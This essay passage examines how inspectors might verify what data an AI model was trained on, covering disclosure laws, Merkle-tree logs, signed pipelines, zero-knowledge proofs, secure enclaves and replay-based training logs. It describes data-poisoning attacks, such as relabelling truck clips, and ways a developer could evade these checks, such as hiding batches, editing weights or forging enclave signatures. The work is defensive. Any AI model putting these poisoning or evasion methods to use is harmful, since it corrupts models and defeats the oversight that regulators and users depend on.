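A drug manufacturer that buys a language model has a harder time showing that its test data were independent of the training data. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that the buyer can't prove this, because it can't inspect the training corpus and so can't rule out that the corpus contained its test cases or documents just like them. This slightly overstates the problem. Section 6 lets the buyer collect test data after training has ended, and incident reports written last week can't have been in a corpus that closed last year. But incident reports follow templates,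 so the corpus may well have contained near-equivalents. The buyer also has to take the supplier's word for when training ended and, as Drapeau points out, may not be able to tell when the supplier changes the model.

### Where the comparison strains

Most web pages have no author whom an inspector could question. Laboratories have a milder version of this problem with the supplies they buy. A laboratory does not grow the grain in its animal feed, so it answers for its own part, such as testing the feed for contaminants and recording the results. A developer could likewise answer for when it fetched a page, which filters the page passed and how often the page was used in training. That would account for the developer's own conduct. But the developer may be unable to tell a poisoned page from any other, whereas a laboratory can test feed for a particular contaminant.

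An inspectorate could check the records of 9.7 billion documents by sampling, without reading them all, because the sample it needs hardly depends on the size of the corpus. If 1% of documents have faulty records, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Three hundred documents are therefore enough to catch widespread carelessness in a corpus of any size, but they would almost certainly miss a targeted attack. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents among those 9.7 billion, as many as the attack described earlier used, a sample of 300 would have about one chance in 130,000 of including even one. Inspectors could use sampling to check whether a developer keeps proper records, but not to establish that the corpus is clean. Benchmark runs are small enough for an inspector to check every answer.

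Another problem is that very few people could do the inspections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that government agencies have few AI experts, if any. Medicines regulators have also long had to manage with limited inspection staff. EMA's work plan includes choosing sites by risk, relying on inspections by other countries' authorities, doing some assessments remotely, and training inspectors on Annex 22 once the text is final. AI inspectors would have one advantage, because only a small number of companies train the largest models, while drug inspectors have to cover factories across the world. Agencies could also leave routine checking to quality units inside the companies, as FDA does. But Kerbio's quality unit missed all the important problems, so someone would still have to inspect the quality units.

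Developers say little about their data partly because competitors would like to copy it. Inspectors could check the data without revealing it to competitors, just as drug inspectors read companies' confidential records without publishing them. Shen and colleagues mention a US court ruling that let data owners inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use, so confidential access is possible in practice.

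Whether developers would agree to inspection without a court order depends on what they stand to lose. McGhee reports a case from Alstrup's talk in which a drug company relied on a cloud supplier's assurances about an important computer system, and the supplier then refused to deal with auditors. Approval of the company's product came four months late. The supplier's refusal harmed the company because it needed a regulator's permission to sell the product. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot often needs no such permission, so an inspectorate for AI would need some other penalty for refusal.

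Lawsuits create a further difficulty. A copyright owner's lawyers would ask for a detailed record of every source, so a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to write less down. FDA handles a similar problem by not normally asking for quality units' findings. An AI inspectorate couldn't do the same for corpus records, because those are the records it would be there to inspect.

### What AI law requires so far

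The EU has gone furthest on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission issued a template in July 2025, and the duty began that August. Anthropic's completed template for Claude Opus 5 is one example. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

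The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those in health care and criminal justice. Their training and test data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and providers must document how they collected and processed the data. These requirements are closer to laboratory rules, though "as far as possible" gives providers a lot of discretion.

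California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain personal or copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues note that the law sets no standard format for the summary, assigns no agency to enforce the requirement and does not provide for audits. The state's attorney general could probably sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

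From 2028, a new Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), describes the law as similar to New York's, which deals with safety frameworks and incident reports. Auditors working under a law of that kind might never have reason to examine training data.

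### Why disclosure is not verification

Shen and colleagues argue that legislators who write laws like these ask for information that doesn't serve their stated purpose, don't provide for anyone to check it, and wrongly assume that publishing it will change what companies do.

To show the first mistake, the paper sorts disclosure into four levels. The first is description, such as the number of documents and the kinds of source. The second is answers to questions about whether a particular document is in the corpus, the third is access to part of the corpus, and the fourth is access to all of it. Most current duties require only description. A person who wants to know whether a model trained on their medical history needs at least the second level, as does a researcher who wants to know whether it trained on a particular test question. No current policy requires that level. Anyone who wants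 to check the developer's answer needs the corpus itself.

The paper's main evidence on enforcement comes from food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as an example to follow. When FDA sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. FDA and the US Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Both agencies have many scientists, and measuring the vitamins in a carton of juice is far easier than finding out what went into an AI model. A developer that honestly summarizes its training data can also face a copyright claim that costs far more than a fine for a vague summary.

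Even accurate disclosure may not have the intended effect. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for makers than declaring too little. AI developers could similarly list thousands of sources in no useful order, or write only "publicly available online content". Customers who objected to a developer's sources might also find that every other model had used the same ones.

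The argument is convincing against a law that only requires companies to publish a form. It is much weaker against the laboratory system, where inspectors compare the report with the raw data and regulators can refuse to rely on the results. Some of the paper's recommendations would bring disclosure laws closer to that system. The paper proposes that each law name a responsible agency, give it enough money and set penalties in proportion to the offence. It also suggests a common reporting format and a larger role for outsiders who can analyse what companies disclose.

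Inspectors with full access would still need to decide what to look for. The obvious method, searching the corpus for the exact words of a test question or copyrighted passage, would miss paraphrases and translations. A developer could delete every exact copy, pass the search and keep most of the benefit by training on these other versions. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models joined fragments to reproduce passages word for word, although their training data didn't contain the passages in that form.

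Checking whether a corpus is complete is harder still. A checker can test whether a model trained on a document the developer has listed by comparing how readily the model predicts that document with how readily it predicts similar ones it was not trained on. To find documents the developer left off the list, the checker would have to guess what they were. A developer could train on a stolen test set, delete it and the matching log entries, and then show an inspector an archive in which every remaining record was in order.

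## The case for signed and fingerprinted data

The developer in that example could hide the stolen test set because it controlled the only copy of its records. Suppose it had to hash its whole training archive and publish the result before training began. An inspector who hashed the archive a year later would get a different result if even one document or log entry were missing. The developer would have to either leave the test set in the archive, where the inspector could find it, or keep it out of the archive from the start and train on it secretly.

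Supporters of cryptographic provenance want every step between the crawl and the finished model to end with a hash and a signature, so that whoever carries out the next step can check what they received. Hashing covers every document, so it would catch even a tiny change made after the developer published the hash, which an inspector's random sample could miss. Ordinary software has relied on hashes and signatures for decades, and they cost far less than proving what a training run computed.

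### A Merkle tree for four documents

A single hash of the whole corpus would show that something had changed but not where, and checking one document against it would require having all the others. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, solves both problems. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a widely used way to build one.

Take a corpus of four toxicology reports, each of which a chemist has labelled "toxic" or "safe".

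1. Hash each report together with its label. This gives h1, h2, h3 and h4, the leaves of the tree.
2. Join h1 and h2 end to end and hash the result to get h12. Do the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get the root.

With SHA-256 the root is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the corpus. Now suppose someone changes the label on report 3 from "toxic" to "safe". The asterisks mark the hashes that change:

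```
             root*
           /       \
        h12         h34*
       /   \       /    \
     h1     h2   h3*     h4
```

Anyone who kept the old tree can find the altered report by comparing it with the new one from the root down. h12 is the same in both trees, so the first two reports are unchanged. h34 differs, and below it only h3 differs, so the third report was altered.

This works only if the leaf covers the label as well as the text. If the developer had hashed the text of report 3 alone, the root would have stayed the same when the label changed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training ledger whose root covers a list of document IDs. Unless those IDs are hashes of the documents, someone could rewrite a document under its old ID and the root would still match.

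To prove that report 3 belongs to the corpus, the developer gives the checker the report, its position and two hashes, h4 and h12. The checker hashes the report to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. This is called an inclusion proof. The checker never sees the other three reports. Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 30 is just over a billion, a proof for a corpus of a billion documents needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A proof for the 9.7 billion documents of Olmo 3 would need up to 34 hashes.

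A developer can also prove that a document is absent from the corpus. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives every possible document a fixed place in the tree, so the developer only has to show that the place is empty. A secret key scrambles the places and random numbers disguise the leaves, so the proof doesn't reveal the neighbouring documents. A developer could then prove to an author whether a particular book is in the corpus without opening the corpus to anyone.

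### Why the root goes into a public log before training

A developer that keeps the root to itself can change a label, rebuild the tree and show the inspector the new root. Somebody else therefore has to hold the root, and the usual proposal is a public log that lets people add entries but not remove them.

Such logs already protect the web. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, to that attack. The logs let a website's owner notice a false certificate, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that today's version begins with all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order. The proof is short. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, someone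 who kept the root of the four-entry log needs only one more hash to check that the seven-entry log starts with the same four entries.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging the hashes of training datasets before training starts. A developer that waited until afterwards could remove documents it did not want to defend before hashing the data. Logging early is less convenient because developers often change the mix of data during training, and each change would need a new entry, but these entries would give an inspector a dated history of the changes.

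A dishonest log operator could still show the inspector one version of the log and the developer another. Laurie and colleagues accept that people therefore have to trust the operator. In a newer draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, outside parties check and countersign each log and may also keep copies (IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026)).

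### A signed pipeline

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested what can happen when training labels are left unprotected. The model identifies vehicles from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 84% were of cars and under 3% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars and trained the model three times. On average, the poisoned models classed about 96% of new truck recordings as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks are so rare in the data that misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than three percentage points.

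The attack is less surprising given that those 48 clips were about a quarter of the truck clips in the training data. Overall accuracy did not reveal the attack because it stayed the same, though it should have fallen by about 2.6 points if the clean model had recognised most trucks. The clean model may already have been mistaking many trucks for something else, such as buses, or accuracy on other vehicles may have risen.

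In Dahme's proposed defence, each stage of the pipeline signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature before it starts. Once the sound features are ready, a program builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a clip's ID, its label, the hash of the recording and the hash of the features. The root can go into an append-only log. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result doesn't match the original. The signatures use a method designed to withstand quantum computers, since an attacker with one could otherwise forge old records years later.

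This would stop anyone who edits the label file after the root is fixed, including an employee. Insiders are a real threat. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. But Dahme's list of possible attackers also includes a compromised labelling company, which could change the labels before signing them, and every later check would then succeed. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would be a better defence in that case, and it needs no cryptography.

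### Which schemes are in use

Several schemes apply these ideas to AI, but the ones that cover training data in most detail are still proposals.

| Scheme | What it records | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Signed records of the files that go into and come out of each step in making software | In use for ordinary software |
| SLSA | How well a software producer protects its build process, in graded levels | In use for ordinary software |
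| Sigstore model signing | Who signed a model's files, and when | Available; some companies sign their models |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The components of a piece of software, with extensions for AI | Established formats |
| Content credentials (C2PA) | The signed history of a photograph or other media file | Some cameras and editing programs write them |
| TAIBOM | Signed links between datasets, code and model | Proposal with a software toolkit |
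| AIBoMGen | A signed CycloneDX list tied to in-toto records of training | Prototype |
| Model lifecycle attestation | A signed chain from corpus to individual answers | One author's draft standard |

Sigstore was a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used program. With it, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, a publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, sends the signature to a public log and never needs the key again. Someone who hijacks the account can also sign models, but the real owner can spot the entry in the log.

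Use of these tools for AI is patchy. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but people who download them have to check the signatures by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has long offered a simpler kind of signing, but fewer than 2% of models used it in studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. At a conference in October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell described AI models as still not covered by SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials. Model signing also does not cover training data, although OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, hosted a proposal to cover models and datasets in a single signed list.

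A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI. Each dataset gets a signed record with its hash, source, licence and time of access. Further records cover the training code and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and link them to the datasets. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can look up every model that used it.

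Safronov and colleagues, who designed TAIBOM, compare it with SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks that they chose and scored themselves. Both older formats can list a dataset with its hash, but the researchers fault them for not tying the dataset cryptographically to the model trained on it. The formats don't prevent such a link. *AIBoMGen* (2026) adds one to CycloneDX by running the training job on its own platform, which then signs the list. The developer no longer writes its own record, but everyone has to trust the platform and its one signing key.

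The comparison also credits TAIBOM with detecting poisoned data. TAIBOM would detect changes made to a dataset after signing, but a dataset that was already poisoned would get a valid signature. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure, and they have yet to work out how to withdraw signatures from a dataset that turns out to be bad. For very large datasets they suggest signing only a sample of the data, which would let an attacker alter the rest undetected.

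A crawler could keep a photograph's content credentials as proof of which camera or news agency it came from. But developers usually decompress, crop and resize images before training (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025), so they would have to check the credential first and then sign a record of their own changes. A credential for one photograph also can't show which other photographs are in the corpus.

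*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most ambitious design. The developer signs the Merkle root of its corpus, then signs the weights with a reference to that root. Signing continues this way through deployment, so that each answer from the model carries a signature that can be traced back to the corpus. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and publication there doesn't imply endorsement. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October.

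In two fields of Sharif's example record for a corpus, the developer claims that all the data are licensed and that screening for poison flagged no documents. The signature would stop the developer from later denying that it made these claims, which could matter in court, but it would not show that they are true, because a careless or dishonest developer can sign false claims.

### Harmless changes

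Saving a web page in a different character encoding changes its hash, even though readers see the same text. This sensitivity also weakens proofs that data is absent from a corpus. A developer could delete a test question, keep a copy with one extra space, and still prove that the original question isn't there.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, show how hard it is to verify models by exact matching. People who run open models on their own computers usually download a compressed version, often made by a third party, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. In principle, anyone could check such a version by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. Even for four that disclosed more than most, they couldn't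 reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details. After working out two missing settings, one of which affects how the software rounds numbers, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

Outsiders repeating a developer's filtering of a corpus could run into the same problem. A classifier might score a page just above the cut-off on one chip and just below it on another, and the two corpora would then have different roots. A checker could allow small differences, as Sharif's draft does for compressed models, but attackers can exploit the allowance. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding error, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test. Agreeing on the settings in advance is safer. One compiler setting made the compressed files identical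 on every machine Liu and Tsai tested, with almost no loss of quality.

Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six AI models that install software for researchers. None ran a command to verify what it was installing, including the most expensive hosted model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest. Dahme's training program avoids this problem because it checks the root automatically and does not start if the check fails.

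### What cryptography adds to ALCOA+

Hashes and public logs would have made some of the laboratory frauds harder. If Kerbio had been required to log a hash of each day's animal weights that same day, the log's dates would have exposed the employee who filled in days 1 to 26 afterwards. An outside log proves that a record existed by a certain time, so it does much to keep records contemporaneous. But the employee could still have invented a weight each morning and logged it on time.

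Signatures make records attributable, as long as people don't share their keys the way Huatongwei's staff shared a password. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the logged record, but not that the logged record was the original. If Huatongwei had logged hashes of its handwritten copies of machine readings, those copies would have passed the check. Software can check that records are consistent, for instance that the counts of documents entering and leaving a filter add up, once somebody has decided which totals to compare.

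People still have to make records legible and keep them available. A 32-byte root in a public log may last for decades, but nobody can rebuild a corpus from it, and a developer that has deleted the corpus can no longer prove anything about what was in it. Cryptography also can't make a record accurate when it is created, so it couldn't have exposed the false solvent report.

Completeness is the hardest to judge. After a developer has published a root, it can't remove a document without detection, which is an improvement over an archive that only the developer controls. But the root covers only the documents that the developer chose to include. It also doesn't show that the model was trained on those documents, as Meiklejohn and colleagues concede, so a developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and train on another. To rule that out, a checker needs evidence about the training run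 itself.

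## The case for proving what a model was trained on

Evidence about a training run has to show that the finished weights came from the logged corpus and no other data. Otherwise a developer could use the last hour of the run to train on a stolen copy of the 1,000 secret questions about handling solvents without logging it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a model's trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced its weights. One method the paper proposes relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The trainer hands over the data in training order, along with copies of the weights saved during training, and the verifier checks each copy for this effect.

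### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A training program adjusts a model's weights in small steps called updates, each using one batch of documents. The trainer can prove that a model trained on a particular document by pointing to one update that used it, but proving that the model never did requires accounting for every update.

Looking for traces of recently learned text can't show that a trainer used only the declared documents. If the trainer used all of them and added undeclared ones, the verifier would still find every expected trace. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested the method on runs with added data and found that it didn't reliably detect the additions.

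Even a complete record of the updates does not rule out that the model learned the solvent questions. It may have started from weights already trained on them. The trainer could also hide the questions inside the training program, or use another model exposed to them to write some of the declared training examples.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The trainer rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. It commits to all the numbers involved, including the weights and every intermediate result, and then proves that they satisfy the equations. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the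 trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so most of the equations are long sums. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y produces these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

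1. The trainer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) = 14, the trainer now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14.
3. The trainer sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14, then picks a random y, say 3, which gives h(3) = 2.
4. The trainer opens its commitment at the point (5, 3), and the verifier confirms that f(5, 3) is 2.

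A trainer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3x. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost always gives another false number that the trainer must defend, here 19 instead of 14. The error carries through to the last step, where it contradicts the commitment. Real systems choose x and y from an enormous range, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Four numbers take two rounds, and a billion take only 30, although the trainer still has to process all billion.

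*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before training, the trainer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the training settings. For each update, the trainer then proves that the batch came from the dataset, that the program calculated the update correctly, and that it started from the weights the previous update produced. A final step combines these proofs into one file of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds.

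This would catch the developer with the stolen questions if it had used them in fine-tuning. An update that used a question from outside the dataset would have no valid proof, and leaving that update out would break the chain from the starting weights to the final ones. The dataset can stay secret, and so can the choice of examples for each batch, which adds about 6% to the proving time. The proofs need whole-number approximations, which raise the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

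The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks far smaller than today's language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later system, Kaizen, that proved the training of an image classifier. Xia and colleagues ran the *VeriLoRA* (2025) software, which proves LoRA updates on models with billions of parameters, on a single A100 graphics processor. The times below come from different machines and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

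| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One update of all the weights | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One update of all the weights | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA update, 2,048 tokens | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA update, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds |
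| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA update, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds |

Akgül and colleagues' main experiment used 200,000 examples in batches of 64, or 3,125 updates. At 17 seconds per update, one machine would need about 15 hours to prove them all. A company that sells fine-tuned models to hospitals might accept that, but it's hard to say how long the company's own model would take without knowing the size of the model.

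According to Xia and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter update takes about 11,100 times as long with a proof as without one, while VeriLoRA's designers reported about 1,000 times. The lower figure is more plausible, because the higher one implies that an ordinary update took 0.023 seconds. Just running a model of that size on 2,048 tokens requires roughly 14 trillion multiplications, which would take an A100 about 0.09 seconds at its advertised top speed.

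Even if proving took 1,000 times as long as training, the proof for a month of training would keep the same machines busy for over 80 years. Proofs are slow partly because they have to cover every intermediate value. To prove one LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one graphics processor only by handling one layer at a time. Proving an update to all the weights, as in training a base model, would take even more work. Liang and colleagues call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type.

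Their own system instead has the trainer prove how well the finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, and the computation needed for the proof no longer depends on how long training lasted. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. If the model predicted the solvent questions suspiciously well, the auditor would have reason to think it had been trained on them. But an ordinary result wouldn't prove that it hadn't been, and a trainer could also train the model to pass such audits.

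For now, then, zero-knowledge proofs of language-model training are practical only for fine-tuning. This leaves a large gap, because nobody has proved what data produced the base model that fine-tuning starts from. If the base model had already learned the solvent questions, a valid proof of the fine-tuning would not reveal this.

### Secure enclaves

Verifiers can avoid most of this cost if they are willing to rely on a chip's signature instead of a mathematical proof. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor. Other programs on the machine, including the operating system, normally can't read or change what is inside. A trainer could use one as follows:

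1. The trainer loads the training program into the enclave, and the chip computes a hash of the code.
2. The program hashes the corpus as it reads it, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
3. The chip signs a statement containing all three hashes, with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the hashes with those of a program it has reviewed, the root in the public log, and the released model.

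If the trainer continued training outside the enclave, the released weights would no longer match the statement. As with the other methods, the verifier still has to ask where the starting weights came from.

The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer guards its keys and that the enclave's designers made no serious mistakes. The training program also has to be free of bugs that would let in other data, because the chip would sign the hash of a faulty program too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that an enclave, like a signature, can guarantee which website a page came from but not that the page is correct.

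Researchers have found many weaknesses in enclaves. In 2025 academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory, extract the signing keys and use them to sign false statements. Chip makers generally say they don't design enclaves to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers, but much less reassuring when a large AI developer that might cheat owns the data centre. A developer that rents its computers would need the cloud provider's help, or at least access to the building, to carry out such an attack.

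The published running times are encouraging, but they don't come from training a whole large model inside enclaves. Akgül and colleagues measured 3% to 6% extra running time with an enclave that held only the software for selecting batches and preparing data for the proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs covered the update calculations, which ran outside the enclave.

The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also does most of the fine-tuning outside protected hardware. The trainer commits to intermediate results during training, and trusted hardware later recomputes a random sample of them. Xia and colleagues report a training overhead of 11% to 36%, depending on the model. The trainer must also store the intermediate results, which took up 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a dataset of 200,000 examples would need roughly 17 to 30 terabytes.

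### Recording every update and replaying a few

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. Chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. Other researchers soon used this tolerance to forge logs that passed, in some cases with less work than honest training. Akgül and colleagues add that a trainer can choose which logs to show. The method is also slow and expensive because it requires saving and repeating large parts of a training run.

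In September 2026 Liu and Sharma published a much cheaper version. A recording program runs alongside the training and writes a log that they call a tape. The tape begins with a single-use number for the run, a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the training program. The recording program then does the following for each update:

1. It records a short summary of the current weights and a hash of the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight, usually from running averages of earlier updates. The recording program also records hashes of the batch.
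2. After the update, it summarises the new weights and hashes the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from these records, and this decides whether to replay the update. In most of the tests it replayed 1% of updates.
4. If it replays the update, it runs the declared training program again from the same weights and batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and never uses that signing key again.

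The random number depends on the batch and the result, so the trainer can't know which updates the program will replay until it is too late to change them. The program replays them on the same machine during training, so it doesn't have to allow for differences between chips. The verifier reads the finished tape and doesn't repeat any training.

#### Summarising the weights

Hashing billions of weights after every update would take too long, so Liu and Sharma use what they call a sketch. Suppose one row of a weight matrix holds 1,000 weights. The program combines them into ten totals, using ten fixed sets of random multipliers, and hashes only the totals. Liu and Sharma prove that altering ten or fewer of the weights would change at least one total. Altering more could leave every total unchanged, but the more weights are altered, the better the program's chance of finding the change when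 it compares individual weights.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use for training, so Liu and Sharma also tested the sketch by trying to defeat it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model honestly and then adjusted the finished weights to change its behaviour while keeping the totals the same. The sketch detected every adjustment that meaningfully changed the model's output.

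#### Looking up a document

The program makes two kinds of hash for each batch. An ordinary hash covers the whole batch, and a rolling hash covers every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length, so a verifier can search for a single passage.

The rolling hash treats the tokens as the digits of a number. Suppose the tokens are 5, 2, 7 and 4, and the program hashes passages of three tokens in base 10. The hash of the first passage is 527. To get the hash of the next one, the program subtracts 500, multiplies the remaining 27 by 10 and adds 4, which gives 274. This is much faster than computing each hash from scratch. Real tokens have larger values, so the program uses a larger base and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

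A verifier can check whether test questions were in the training data with only the finished model and its tape. For a particular solvent question, the verifier hashes the question in the same way and looks for the hash on the tape. A match means that the question was in a declared batch. If there is no match and the tape is accurate, the model didn't train on that exact wording, though it may have trained on a version with a few words changed, which wouldn't match. If the trainer also publishes the data, the verifier can check that the model trained on all of it.

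The tape also has to rule out questions hidden in the training program, so the protocol limits the program's size. The limit would keep out a large dataset, but 1,000 short questions take up very little space.

#### Tests up to two billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. To test whether it could detect cheating, they replaced, added or removed training sequences without changing the declared data. With 1% of updates replayed, the system almost always detected changes at or above the scale at which poisoning is known to work.

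For the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on two graphics processors, recording and replaying increased running time to at most 1.19 times normal and memory use to at most 1.11 times normal. In a short test on the smallest model, training with and without the recorder gave identical results. A 19% increase in running time is very small compared with the time needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof. But the largest commercial models have far more parameters and train on thousands of processors, and nobody has published a test of the system at that scale.

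### How many false updates a replay catches

A developer that wants to train on the stolen questions without showing them on the tape has to record the hash of some other batch. That makes the update false, because the recorded batch doesn't produce the recorded result. If the program replays each update with probability p, one false update goes undetected with probability 1 − p, and k false updates all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

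If p is 1%, a single false update escapes 99% of the time. The chance that 250 false updates all escape is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%, so the program catches a developer who makes that many about 92% of the time.

| False updates | Chance of catching at least one, replaying 1% | Chance of catching at least one, replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
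| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The program might not catch a developer that trained on 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to compromise models in the poisoning experiments, because k counts updates rather than documents. Large models often process millions of tokens in a single update, enough for thousands of documents, so all 250 could go into one batch, as could the 1,000 solvent questions. Liu and Sharma spread their false data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. A model might learn less from documents that it sees all at once, and a developer that repeated them in later batches would run a greater risk of being caught. Even so, a developer that made ten false updates would go undetected about 90% of the time.

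With 250 false updates, about one run in twelve would escape detection, so a developer with a small model could repeat the training until it got a clean tape. To prevent this, the protocol issues a new single-use number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Somebody has to keep a list of runs, much as a laboratory's quality unit keeps its master schedule. Large training runs often crash, so whoever keeps the list would also need a fair way to handle accidental interruptions.

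The formula applies to false updates that change both the weights and the optimizer's state, as training on different data normally does. The guarantee is much weaker if someone edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer's state alone. In the worst case, the edit also leaves the sketch unchanged, and the only protection is that each replay compares one randomly chosen weight. If 1% of updates are replayed and the edit altered 1% of the weights, the chance of catching one such update would be one in 10,000. Over 250 such updates, it would be about 2.5%. Liu and Sharma tried to make useful edits of this kind and failed, but their proof doesn't rule them out.

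### Who controls the recorder

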